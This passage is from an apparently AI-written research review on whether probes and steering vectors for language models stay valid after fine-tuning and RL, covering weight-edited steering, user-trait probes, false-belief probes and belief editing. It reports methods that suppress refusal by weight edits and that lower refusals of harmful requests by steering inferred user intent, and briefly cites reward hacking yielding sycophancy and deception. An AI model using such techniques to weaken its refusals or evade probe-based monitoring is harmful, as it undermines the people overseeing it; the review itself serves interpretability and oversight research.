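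It is also unclear how much of what transferred concerns mathematics. Sinii and colleagues trained a vector at only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it worked mainly by making "To" the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the prompt without the vector recovered about three-quarters of the gain. Part of the overall improvement may come from making the model's choices less random, because the same model without vectors scored 24.8 when it always picked its most probable token. Related models probably share simple tendencies like these, so vectors that rely on them could transfer even if representations of subtler concepts had moved.

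The direction of a useful vector did matter, though. At two middle layers, Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors constrained to be orthogonal to the original one, and these never matched its performance. Unlike the result for cognitive biases, where orthogonal directions did as well as the fitted ones, this makes it less likely that the vector's effect came simply from perturbing the model.

### Steering built into the weights

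In the experiments described so far, researchers added the vector while the model ran. They can also build steering into the weights and then train the model further. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) did this with five instruction-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* They presented an earlier version, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, at a workshop.

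Suppose d is a unit vector for brevity and W is a weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. The part of W that writes along d is d(dᵀW), and the edited matrix is

W′ = W + a · d(dᵀW),

which multiplies everything the matrix writes along d by 1 + a. Subtracting the term instead weakens or removes the direction. Glass and colleagues amplified brevity in this way and, in separate copies of the models, suppressed refusal. They then trained each edited model either by SFT on a general instruction dataset or by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

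The brevity edit cut the average answer from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. The edited models averaged 59.4 tokens after RLHF and 68.6 after SFT. Unedited models averaged 95.9 after RLHF, so RLHF alone does not explain the short answers. After SFT, the three Llama models kept the whole effect, Qwen3-14B kept 29% of it, and SOLAR-10.7B returned to its original length. Qwen's answers were short to begin with, so losing most of the effect lengthened them by only about ten tokens.

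The suppression of refusal survived RLHF almost intact, but SFT undid most of it, even though only about 0.1% of the SFT examples were refusals. Glass and colleagues attribute the difference between the refusal and brevity edits to the training data, because the SFT data contained some refusals but little that directly contradicted brevity. They did not vary the share of refusals, so this explanation is plausible but untested. SFT and RLHF also used different data and settings, so the results don't show that either method preserves edits better than the other.

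Glass and colleagues tested whether the behaviour returned because fine-tuning had reversed the edit. They measured how strongly the weights write along d, ‖dᵀW‖, in the original, edited and fine-tuned models, and calculated how much of the edit's change fine-tuning had undone. The average across all 20 runs was 0.4%, as if the edit had raised the strength from 10 to 15 and fine-tuning had lowered it to 14.98. No run exceeded 2%. Recovery of the weights did not correlate significantly with recovery of the behaviour.

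Training changed the weights along the direction d about 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but the changes were nearly orthogonal to the weights' original pattern of writing to d, so they did not restore it. Glass and colleagues infer that the models recovered their old behaviour through other pathways, which the study did not identify. Checking that an edit is still present in the weights therefore cannot replace testing behaviour.

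### Why a readable direction may stop steering

Adding αv to an activation changes a behaviour by approximately α(g·v), where g is the behaviour's sensitivity to each coordinate of the activation. Training can change g without changing the old probe's scores.

In the example of the four messages from children and adults, the difference of means is v = (2, 0). Suppose the model simplifies its language in proportion to the first coordinate, so g = (1, 0) and adding v raises this tendency by 2. Further training then adds a third coordinate, equal to 1 for children and 0 for adults, and the later layers use it instead of the first. The children's activations become (2, 0, 1) and (4, 2, 1), the adults' become (0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 0), and g becomes (0, 0, 1). The old probe still classifies all four messages correctly, and the model still simplifies its language for children. But adding the old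 vector at any strength has no effect on this tendency, because g·(2, 0, 0) = 0. A refitted difference of means, (2, 0, 1), works again, with half the original effect per unit of α.

Steering with a probe's weights may fail even after the probe is refitted. Fitting puts weight on the coordinates that best separate the classes, but the model may use others. In the example, a probe fitted on the later model could put all its weight on the first two coordinates and still make no errors. Similarly, a probe on R1-Distill could detect a bias from activations that have little influence on the final answer.

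If an old vector fails only because the later model's activations are longer, a larger steering strength α restores the effect. If the later layers have stopped using the direction, a larger α won't help and may make the output incoherent. If the model counteracts the steering as it reasons, steering at the end of the reasoning should work better than at the start. Liu and Sreedhar's results don't distinguish among these explanations.

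Glass and colleagues' fine-tuned models would be good for testing whether g has changed, because the edit is intact but the behaviour has often returned. The researchers predict that steering again along the original direction would no longer control the recovered behaviour, but they did not test this.

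## Probes for what a model holds about people

A goal that refers to people would depend on what the model believes about them, which is separate from its own refusals and reasoning errors. Researchers have fitted probes for a model's opinions of groups such as nurses, for the traits of its user, and for the beliefs of characters in stories. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, fitted probes for groups on base models and applied them to the instruction-tuned versions. The main studies of users and characters fitted their probes on finished chat models, so they give only indirect evidence about further training.

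### Opinions about occupations and countries

Shrivastava and Holtzman used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-2B and Yi-6B. They asked the models for numbers about 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. For each occupation, they asked for figures such as its average IQ, its income, the percentage of women in it, its divorce rate and how many of its members have criminal records. Many of these questions have no good answer, and they endorse none of the numbers. They wanted to predict the model's answer, whether or not it was true.

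The tuned models at first refused 63% of the questions on average, while the base models answered. The researchers still obtained numbers from the tuned models, so they could compare the two sets of answers.

The probe's input does not include the question. The model reads only "This document describes" followed by the name of the country, occupation or person, and the researchers take the residual stream at the last token. Since the answer is a number, the probe is a regression. It chooses the weights w that minimise

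Σᵢ (w·hᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²,

where hᵢ is the activation for entity i, yᵢ is the model's answer about it, and λ keeps the weights small. Shrivastava and Holtzman fitted w on the base model's activations and answers, then applied it unchanged to the tuned model's activations. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the tuned model's answers, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for none.

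Probes fitted directly on the tuned models serve as the performance ceiling. On Gemma-2-9B, they reached correlations of around 0.7 for most attributes and above 0.9 for some. Correlations were lower on the two smaller models, many of them around 0.6. For a country's average IQ, the correlation exceeded 0.8 in all three models.

On many attributes, the base model's probe predicted the tuned model's answers about as well as the refitted probe did. Results were best for countries, and among the occupation attributes, the percentage of women and average IQ transferred best. The tuned Gemma-2-9B had refused the IQ question for 80% of occupations and the question about women for only 10%, so a heavily refused attribute could transfer as well as one the model rarely refused to discuss.

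The base probe sometimes did much worse than the refitted one, especially on political leaders (attributes such as height, years married and hours slept) and invented people (age, daily steps, the weight they can lift). In many of these cases the refitted probe also did poorly. A model has no information about how much an invented person can lift, so a probe's failure there is little evidence of whether training changed how the model represents a concept.

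Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that instruction tuning changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying representations largely alone. This agrees with the finding by Du and colleagues that truth directions survive post-training, but the design behind it leaves some room for doubt. A probe that reproduced the base model's answers exactly would correlate with the tuned model's answers only as well as the base model's answers do. If that correlation is 0.6, the probe scores 0.6, so a low score can mean that the model's opinion changed while the encoding did not.

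A high score is also ambiguous. The researchers seem to have scored the base probe on the same entities they fitted it on, treating the change of model as the new data. A probe with thousands of weights and only 222 countries to fit can nearly memorize a value for each country. It would then transfer if the tuned model encoded each country much as before, even without a general direction for the attribute. Fitting the base probe on some countries and scoring it only on the others would settle this.

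They also tested whether the tuned models use this information by asking them to compare pairs of occupations, 15,000 pairs per attribute, and ranking the occupations from their choices. For average IQ and the percentage of women, the ranking had a rank correlation above 0.7 with the predictions of probes fitted on the tuned model. So the direction matches the model's answers to more than one kind of question, though both kinds name the attribute.

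The study has no text-only baseline, and names alone can reveal a lot. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) predicted the coordinates of places around the world from only the spelling of their names and explained 61% of the variance. Occupation titles probably also hint at pay and status through words like "manager" and "assistant".

### Reading a user's age, or reading their wording

The same doubt is much more serious for probes meant to detect what a model has inferred about its user. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) fitted probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status on Llama-2-Chat-13B. They wanted to build a display that would show people these inferences and let them correct any mistakes.

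Real conversations with labelled users are scarce, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write about 13,900 conversations in which the user had a given trait. For gender, they instructed the models to make sure the conversation reflected it. They then fitted two kinds of probe on the residual stream. For the reading probe, they appended the start of an assistant message, "I think the age of this user is", and took the activation at its last token. For the control probe, which they used for steering, they took the activation at the end of the user's message.

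Garg trained a wording classifier on the same conversations, using only counts of words, word pairs and short character sequences. The table gives accuracies. The last column is the accuracy of a wording classifier trained on the GPT-3.5 conversations and tested on the Llama-2-Chat ones. The released data contain no Llama-2-Chat conversations for education.

| Trait (number of classes) | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording alone | Wording, new writer |
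|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (4) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gender (2) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Education (3) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | – |
| Socioeconomic status (3) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Every reading probe's score falls within the wording classifier's 95% confidence interval, and every control probe scores below the classifier. The classifier does about as well when it sees only the user's turns, so the cues it uses are in what the invented user writes. Its score drops on conversations by a new writer, which suggests that some of these cues come from the style of the model that wrote the conversation rather than the trait.

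Garg expresses such comparisons as the share of the available room that a probe fills,

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is the text-only score and the ceiling, for these published probes, is 1. For gender, the rounded figures give 0.02/0.08 = 0.25. If the floor were one point higher, U would drop to 0.01/0.07, or 0.14, so the ratio is too unstable here to mean much. Garg therefore compares the raw scores for user traits.

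The ratio is more useful for truth. Probes that other researchers had fitted on number comparisons reached 0.97 on Spanish–English translations. A wording classifier trained on the same comparisons was at chance on the translations, at 0.49, so U = 0.48/0.51 = 0.94. Wording that marks a false number comparison doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary, so the truth probe must rely on something the model adds.

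Chen and colleagues argued that their probes were picking up more than the raw text, because accuracy generally rose with layer depth. Garg's results weaken that argument. Later layers could make the same wording cues easier for a linear probe to use, even if the model draws no conclusion about the person.

Garg does not show that Llama-2-Chat lacks a model of its user. The conversations express the user's trait by design, so a probe would score well on them whether it detected the wording or a trait the model had inferred. As Garg notes, only data in which the wording doesn't reveal the trait could distinguish these two possibilities.

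Chen and colleagues also steered the model with the probes, which gives evidence that a wording baseline can't explain. For each trait, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, steered the model towards two contrasting kinds of user, and asked GPT-4 which reply belonged to which. GPT-4 matched them correctly 93% to 100% of the time with the control probes' vectors and 80% to 93% with the reading probes', where guessing would give 50%. In one case, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii before steering, but claimed that no direct flights were available when steered towards low socioeconomic status.

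The user's text was the same in both conditions, so the later layers do respond to this direction by changing the advice. It is less clear that the direction represents a person's income. The vector came from stereotyped conversations, and GPT-4 very likely relied on similar stereotypes when it judged whether the replies fitted the trait. A direction for the kind of conversation people imagine poorer users having would therefore pass the same test.

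### How a probe can outlive its concept

To see why this matters for transfer, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 if the message uses simple wording, and the second is 1 if the model has inferred that the writer is a child. A probe for "child" has weights w = (1, 3) and constant b = −1.5. Further training removes the second coordinate, so the model no longer represents the writer's age.

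| Writer | h before | Score before | h after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child, simple wording | (1, 1) | 2.5 | (1, 0) | −0.5 |
| Adult, complex wording | (0, 0) | −1.5 | (0, 0) | −1.5 |
| Child, complex wording | (0, 1) | 1.5 | (0, 0) | −1.5 |
| Adult, simple wording | (1, 0) | −0.5 | (1, 0) | −0.5 |

An ordinary test set contains mostly writers like the first two. On those writers, the old probe's AUC is 1 both before and after the training, and a refitted probe's would be too. Every frozen-reading test would therefore show that the probe survived, apart from a shifted threshold. But on all four writers, the old probe's AUC falls from 1 to 0.5.

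A comparison with a refitted probe therefore can't reveal the loss unless the test set includes children who write like adults and adults who write like children. Harm probes that detect alarming phrasing could survive training in the same way, although Tsatsos's beat the text-only baseline on XSTest.

### The model's own beliefs as labels

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations instead of role-played users. It prompts the model for its beliefs about the user, because it treats a user model as those beliefs, whether or not they are true. The study covers 13 attributes in three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Some attributes are demographic, such as continent and income. Others concern how the user approaches the AI, such as trust in it or whether their intent is benign.

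For each conversation and attribute, they put a multiple-choice question to the model and recorded the probabilities of its answers, averaged over several phrasings and orders of the options. They then trained two linear maps while keeping the model's weights frozen. The first, A, compresses the activation h at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers, v = Ah. The second, B, writes those numbers into another copy of the model that sees the question but not the conversation:

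h′ = h + Bv.

Training adjusts A and B to make the second copy's answers match the first's as closely as possible. The second copy gets information about the conversation only through v, so v has to carry whatever the model uses to answer questions about the user.

Ordinary linear probes on v recovered the model's beliefs nearly as well as probes on the full activation, which has 32 times as many numbers. Steering through v worked better than steering the full activation. In Llama, it changed the answer to the intended one in 78% of cases, compared with 21% for a difference of means on the full activation and 13% for a random vector. But it also changed answers about the other 12 attributes 37% of the time on average.

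They also compared probes trained on these beliefs with ones trained on stated cues. For the cue data, they put a sentence revealing a trait before an unrelated task and used that trait as the label. Both kinds of probe use the full activation. The table gives macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms and weights rare and common classes equally.

| Model | Cue-trained, on cues | Cue-trained, on real conversations | Belief-trained, on cues | Belief-trained, on real conversations |
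|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The cue-trained probes score almost perfectly on the kind of data they were trained on and poorly on real conversations. Some of the gap may come from the labels, which for real conversations are the model's own guesses about the user. Even so, a researcher who tracked a cue-trained probe through further training could report scores near 0.98 at every checkpoint without learning how the model represents an ordinary user.

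Steering directions for different user attributes can also be very similar. Holmov and colleagues compared four: from adversarial to benign intent, from sceptical to trusting, from low to high tolerance of errors, and from a hostile to a conversational style. The directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, so the models seem to have something closer to a single axis for how cooperative the user is. In Llama, a prompt's position along the intent direction predicted refusal with an AUC of 0.94. Shifting the inferred intent from adversarial to benign lowered refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 62%, while shifting the inferred gender had no more effect than a random vector.

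Safety training is likely to change directions involved in refusal, since refusal directions moved a great deal between base and post-trained models. A probe for a user's continent has no such connection to refusal. Even probes for traits of the same person may therefore differ in how well they survive continued training. This is a guess, since Holmov and colleagues compare separately trained models, not successive versions of one model.

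Their method would suit a comparison of model versions because each version can supply its own labels. A researcher could run the same conversations through an earlier and a later version, ask each what it believes about the user, and apply the earlier version's A to the later version's activations. The informative conversations would be those where the two versions disagree about the user. If the old A still gave the earlier version's belief in those conversations, it would no longer match what the later version believes.

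Cosines between the user vectors of two versions of a model would be less informative. In each of the three models, user vectors had an average cosine of 0.89 to 0.92 with their common centre, which the probes decode as a male, European, middle-income user with benign intent. Two versions could share that default but differ in how they represent other users.

### What a character in a story believes

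To represent a person's beliefs, a model has to distinguish what the person thinks from what is true. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, tested for this with short stories. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Zhu, Zhang and Wang followed each version with a statement about what the pitcher contains, then fitted probes for whether the statement is true from Noor's point of view and whether it is actually true.

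| Noor sees the swap | Statement | True for Noor | True in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Oat milk | No | No |
| No | Almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | Oat milk | Yes | No |

A probe would find it harder to succeed from the words alone on this design than on the user-trait data. Let s = 1 if Noor sees the swap and m = 1 if the statement names the new milk, and suppose a linear classifier gives each case the score as + bm + c, with a positive score meaning "true for Noor". The two true cases need a + b + c > 0 and c > 0, which add up to a + b + 2c > 0. The two false cases need a + c < 0 and b + c < 0, which add up to a + b + 2c < 0. No choice of a, b and c satisfies both. A linear probe can therefore succeed only if the model has already combined what Noor saw with which milk the statement names.

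Zhu and colleagues probed the outputs of individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was actually true. Most were at chance when predicting whether it was true from Noor's point of view, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) repeated the approach on LLaVA-Next-Video, which takes video as input, and found many heads that captured the main character's belief.

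Mistral uses this information poorly. It answered 95% of questions about the character's belief correctly when the belief was true but only 33% when it was false, which is worse than guessing between the two options. Accuracy on false beliefs was still only 30% after steering along the probe direction for the character's point of view. Zhu and colleagues also fitted a probe to the four combinations of the two labels, whether a belief is true for the character and whether it is true in fact. Steering towards "true for the character, false in fact" raised accuracy on false beliefs to 66%.

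Part of this gain could come from steering pushing the model towards answers that contradict the facts, since accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. But that alone would not explain why the share of stories in which the model got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%. The same steering helped less when the model had to predict what the character would do, raising accuracy on false beliefs from 30% to 41%. When the model had to infer a belief from an action, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 22% to 44%, but accuracy on true ones fell from 91% to 61%.

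These stories would test a pointer to people's beliefs across model versions better than the user-trait conversations would. Their labels don't depend on the model's opinion, and they already include cases where belief and fact differ. Mistral-7B's base version is public, and Shire and Kim have already transferred harm probes from it to an instruction-tuned version. If training taught a model to answer the false-belief questions correctly, the information in a few middle-layer heads would have begun to affect its answers, but a frozen probe on those heads might show no change.

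## Concept directions during fine-tuning on mathematics and code

Developers often train a finished assistant further on a narrow task unrelated to people, such as mathematics or coding. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of such training on seven concepts in four instruction-tuned models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Two, sycophancy and stereotypes, concern how the model treats or describes people. The other five concern the model's own conduct: refusal, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), power-seeking, self-awareness and coordination with other AI systems.

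### Three ways of training on the same task

Each model trained on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, or on TACO, a set of programming problems. In ordinary SFT, the model learned to predict reference solutions. A second version of SFT added a penalty for moving away from the original model:

loss = SFT loss + β · KL(new model ‖ original model).

The KL divergence measures how much the new model's next-token probabilities differ from those of a frozen copy of the original, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

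The third method was GRPO, a form of RL. A program scores 16 of the model's answers to each problem, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

Before looking at activations, Elcock and colleagues tested 15 aspects of the models' behaviour, from refusing harmful requests to following formatting instructions. SFT changed the scores by 5.0 percentage points on average and RL by 1.5. Under SFT, 28 of the 60 scores improved and 30 got worse, so training on mathematics and code changed the assistant's behaviour without consistently making it worse.

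### The separation ratio

For refusal, the researchers contrasted harmful with harmless prompts. For the other six concepts, they used pairs of continuations, one showing the behaviour and one not. They took the activation at the last input token and chose the layer that best separated the two kinds of example. With μ_pos and μ_neg as the mean activations of the two kinds, the separation ratio is

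‖μ_pos − μ_neg‖ after training / ‖μ_pos − μ_neg‖ before training.

A ratio below 1 means that the two means have moved closer together, which Elcock and colleagues call compression.

The ratio uses means recomputed on the trained model, so it doesn't use the old direction. Suppose the difference between the class means was (2, 0) before training, and each class formed a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares two possible outcomes of training.

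| | Difference of means | Standard deviation | Ratio | AUC of old direction | AUC of refitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (2, 0) | 1 | – | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Direction turns by 90° | (0, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| All activations shrink by half | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

An old probe can therefore become useless even when the ratio is perfect, or rank examples as well as ever when the ratio is poor. The ratio would be more informative if the researchers had divided each distance by the scatter within the classes. Bhattarai and Alhanai found that this scaled distance predicts how well steering works.

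### Compression under SFT

SFT compressed several concepts, with large changes for refusal and power-seeking, while stereotype and coordination stayed comparatively stable. RL left the distances for most concepts close to their original values. A general shrinkage of activations can't easily explain why SFT affected some concepts more than others, since it would lower all the ratios together. But each concept was measured at its own layer, so a change confined to certain layers could look like a change in certain concepts.

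They also compared each concept's change in distance with the change in the matching behaviour, across the trained models and checkpoints.

| Concept | Correlation with behaviour | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 |
| Refusal | +0.81 | +0.54 to +0.92 |
| Self-awareness | +0.81 | +0.60 to +0.93 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 |
| Stereotype | +0.69 | +0.38 to +0.88 |
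| Corrigibility | +0.65 | +0.29 to +0.85 |
| Coordination | +0.57 | +0.19 to +0.82 |

All seven correlations remain significant after correction for multiple tests. For the two negative ones, Elcock and colleagues suggest that the direction may encode the absence of the behaviour, or that the behavioural score is reversed. The first explanation can't be right, because the distance between two means is the same whichever is subtracted from the other.

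The interval widths imply only about 20 points per concept, and these are not independent because several come from the same starting model. The points also mix training methods. If SFT reliably changes both the distance and the behaviour while RL changes neither, distance and behaviour will correlate across the whole set even if neither predicts the other among the SFT runs. Correlations within the SFT runs alone would better test whether a researcher could monitor behaviour by tracking the distances.

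Under SFT, some behaviours, such as sycophancy, got worse early and later partly recovered, even as the activations moved further from the original model's at every checkpoint. So the model did not recover its behaviour by returning to its old representation, much as Glass and colleagues' models regained their old behaviour without undoing an edit to the weights. A developer therefore can't conclude from normal behaviour after fine-tuning that an old probe is still valid, or from the growing distance that it has failed.

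### What the KL penalty preserves

The penalty kept the models closer to their originals. For two of the models, the average change in behaviour fell from 4.7 points without the penalty to 4.3 at β = 0.05, 3.8 at 0.1 and 2.3 at 0.5. The penalty applies to good and bad changes alike, and it also reduced some of the improvements that SFT made.

Compression eased in the same way. When Qwen2.5-3B trained on mathematics, its refusal ratio was 0.87 at β = 0.05 and 0.92 at higher values of β, so the stronger penalty removed a little over a third of the compression. The effect is modest and comes from one model and one random seed. The penalty applies to the model's predictions on mathematics, not to its activations or to harmful requests, so limiting changes in those predictions seems to have partly preserved an unrelated concept.

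A KL penalty on outputs does not guarantee that a concept's direction stays fixed. A model could rotate its representation of refusal and adjust its later layers to match, producing the same outputs and a KL divergence of zero. For preserving a pointer to people, penalizing movement of the concept's direction would be more direct. Elcock and colleagues mention the possibility of constraining fine-tuning through concept representations but did not try it.

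The KL term does not explain why RL changed so little. The GRPO runs also included one, but its coefficient was 0.005, a tenth of the smallest value tried with SFT. The two coefficients aren't strictly comparable, because the runs computed the divergence on different text, but the changes under GRPO were smaller despite a much weaker penalty.

### Directions in other RL-trained models

Other studies measured concept directions more directly, and most found that RL hardly moved them. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple shape to describe the region that a concept's examples occupy. The shape's axis is the average direction of the activations, its span is the largest cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between any example and the axis, and its norm band is the range of activation lengths.

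In one experiment, Qwen2-VL, a model that takes images as input, went through 200 steps of RL on questions about pictures. The experiment covered 1,000 everyday visual concepts, including "police" and "coach". The concepts' axes rotated almost only in the last layer, by a cosine distance of about 0.026, or 13 degrees. For comparison, across several models, two axes fitted to separate sets of 50 examples in the same unchanged model differed by 0.014 on average.

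The second experiment is closer to Elcock and colleagues' training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 school mathematics problems for 750 steps of GRPO and tracked 18 concepts, each defined by a group of words in such problems. The average axis moved by a cosine distance of less than 0.000007, or about a fifth of a degree. The concept defined by words for people was among those that changed most. Its span narrowed in the last layer and its norm band shifted in the middle layers.

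That is the closest thing in these experiments to a direction for "human", but the change is weak evidence of drift because span and norm band depend on the most extreme example. Tang and colleagues found that setting the boundary at the 95th percentile instead of the maximum reduced the average span to 71–83% of its original value. One unusual sentence could therefore account for much of a change in shape.

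Like Lu and colleagues' role vectors, the axes are plain averages with nothing subtracted, so they hide small movements. The measure can still show large changes. When the CLIP model was trained from scratch to match images with captions, its last-layer axes ended with cosines of only about 0.13 to 0.35 to the axes from an early checkpoint.

Tsatsos instead reports the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In a preliminary run, he compared each of his four base models with a public checkpoint trained from it by RL alone. Activations for the same prompt had an average cosine of at least 0.9998 between the two models, and their harm directions had a cosine of at least 0.999. The AUC of the base model's probe changed by at most 0.002. In distilled versions of the same base models, the harm direction rotated by at least 30 degrees, and activation cosines were 0.79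 to 0.96. Tsatsos cautions that these RL checkpoints are not evidence about RL in general.

### An RL checkpoint whose direction did move

The exception is *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026), which examines the assumption behind DiRL, a training method that extracts a direction separating reasoning from memorisation once, before RL, and then uses it to guide the model's exploration. DiRL is a small practical case of training that depends on an old vector, so it matters whether the vector still represents the same concept afterwards.

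Nabi ran 200 reasoning problems and 200 factual questions through Qwen3-0.6B and through a public version trained with GRPO on school mathematics. The difference-of-means directions of the two models had an average cosine of 0.45 across the 28 layers, with a low of 0.17. Directions from fitted probes gave almost the same average. Within the original model, the directions from the two methods had a cosine of 0.85, so the choice of method doesn't explain the low similarity between models. Activations for the same prompt differed between the models by an average cosine distance of 0.24. Even so, probes fitted to each model separated the two kinds of question with an AUC of 1.00.

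Nabi concludes that the information survived while its geometry changed. But a classifier given only the words of the questions had an AUC of 0.99, so the refitted probes may be detecting vocabulary that any version of the model would encode. Nabi also did not apply the old direction to the new model.

The perfect AUCs make it hard to guess how well the old directions would have worked in the new model. Suppose the two kinds of question form round Gaussian clouds in the new model, with centers six standard deviations apart. A refitted direction then has an AUC that rounds to 1.00. An old direction with a cosine of 0.45 separates the clouds by 2.7 standard deviations, for an AUC of 0.97, and one with a cosine of 0.17 has an AUC of 0.77. So the old direction could work nearly as well as a refitted one in most layers and poorly in a few.

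The table sets the RL results side by side. The measures differ, so only large contrasts mean much.

| Study | RL training | What the researchers compared | Cosine before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, mathematics | 750 steps | Axes of 18 word concepts | Above 0.99999 on average |
| Tang and colleagues, images | 200 steps | Last-layer axes of everyday visual concepts | About 0.97 |
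| Tsatsos | Public checkpoints | Harm direction | At least 0.999 |
| Nabi | One public checkpoint, details unknown | Reasoning against factual recall | 0.45 on average |

Nabi's checkpoint has the least certain history. Nabi did not train it and does not know its learning rate or number of steps, so it is unclear whether the large change came from an aggressive RL run or from something else in its training. Even so, the result is a warning that the small changes seen elsewhere are not guaranteed.

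### Gentle by nature, or small runs

There is good reason to expect RL on checkable tasks to leave unrelated concepts alone, because GRPO weights each answer by comparing it with other answers to the same problem. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. These weights add up to zero, so a trait that all the answers share, such as a polite tone, gets no overall push. SFT pushes the model towards every token of the reference solution, including its style, and pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

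Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, offer a similar explanation for why RL changes fewer weights than SFT. They compared public models before and after each stage of training. RL, in which they include preference methods such as DPO, left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. They conjecture that RL changes fewer weights mainly because it trains on text close to what the model would write anyway, and they found that KL penalties had little effect on the share of weights that changed.

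Their largest example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained from its base model using only RL. After more than 8,000 steps, about 40 times as many as in Elcock and colleagues' runs, 86% of its weights had not changed. Even long RL runs therefore leave most weights unchanged.

Concept directions can change even when most weights do not. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the weight changes were spread over all the layers and could affect activations in almost any direction, so any concept direction might be affected. DPO left 81% to 95% of the weights unchanged in the models they examined, yet the same method made OLMo-3 much harder to steer towards evil.

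The count of unchanged weights also depends on rounding. The models store their weights in a 16-bit format with about eight significant binary digits. Near 0.01, the format's values are about 0.00006 apart, so a total change of 0.00002 to a weight of that size is lost when the model is saved. A high share of unchanged weights may therefore partly reflect small updates.

The main alternative explanation for Elcock and colleagues' results is that the weight updates were small. Their optimiser moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so the sum of the learning rates over all steps gives a rough limit on how far a weight can move.

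| Task | Method | Steps | Peak learning rate | Sum of learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | RL | 150 | 0.000005 | 0.00075 |
| Mathematics | SFT | 351 | 0.00002 | 0.0035 |
| Code | RL | 200 | 0.000005 | 0.0010 |
| Code | SFT | 420 | 0.00001 | 0.0021 |

The SFT sums are halved to account for a learning rate that rises at the start and then falls. By this estimate, SFT could move the weights nearly five times as far as RL on mathematics and about twice as far on code. SFT changed behaviour about three times as much as RL, so the difference in how far the weights could move might account for most of the gap. If so, the gap should be wider for mathematics than for code, but the reported averages combine the two tasks and so can't test this.

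One reason to think the difference is real is that almost all of Elcock and colleagues' RL runs continued until the reward stopped rising, so they didn't end before the model had learned the task. Tang and colleagues' mathematics run, by contrast, raised accuracy on new problems only from 51.2% to 53.6%. Because the model learned so little, the direction's shift of only a fraction of a degree is weak evidence about the effect of RL.

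Developers' longer post-training runs give some evidence that RL changes unrelated concepts little, since the evaluation-awareness and refusal directions in the Olmo models hardly moved after SFT. Most plausibly, RL on checkable tasks moves unrelated concepts less than SFT does, but by a smaller margin than these comparisons suggest.

The reason to expect this is the reward more than RL itself. When a model of human preferences does the scoring, the answers in a group differ in the traits that human-related concepts describe, such as flattery or respect for the user's wishes, so the weights no longer cancel. Elcock and colleagues cite earlier work in which imperfect or exploitable rewards produced sycophancy, deception and broader misalignment. RL with a preference model is a much harder test for a direction such as sycophancy than RL on arithmetic.

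A fairer comparison of SFT and RL would stop both at the same task score, or at the same KL divergence from the original model, and then apply the original model's probes unchanged. Elcock and colleagues saved intermediate checkpoints from both, so they could run much of this test without further training.

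## Probes for who and what is real after a model's beliefs are edited

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is meant to change a model's beliefs about the world, unlike training on mathematics or code, which gives a model little reason to change them. Researchers describe an alternate reality, have a language model write thousands of documents set in it, and train the target model to predict that text, as in pretraining. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) used SDF to make models believe in an invented company. They then applied truth probes fitted on the unmodified models to statements that various people and things exist.

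Belief editing is the closest available test of whether a probe survives a change in what a model believes about the world. It is an odd test because the editing teaches the model falsehoods, whereas continued training would normally add to its knowledge.

### Two ways to add the documents

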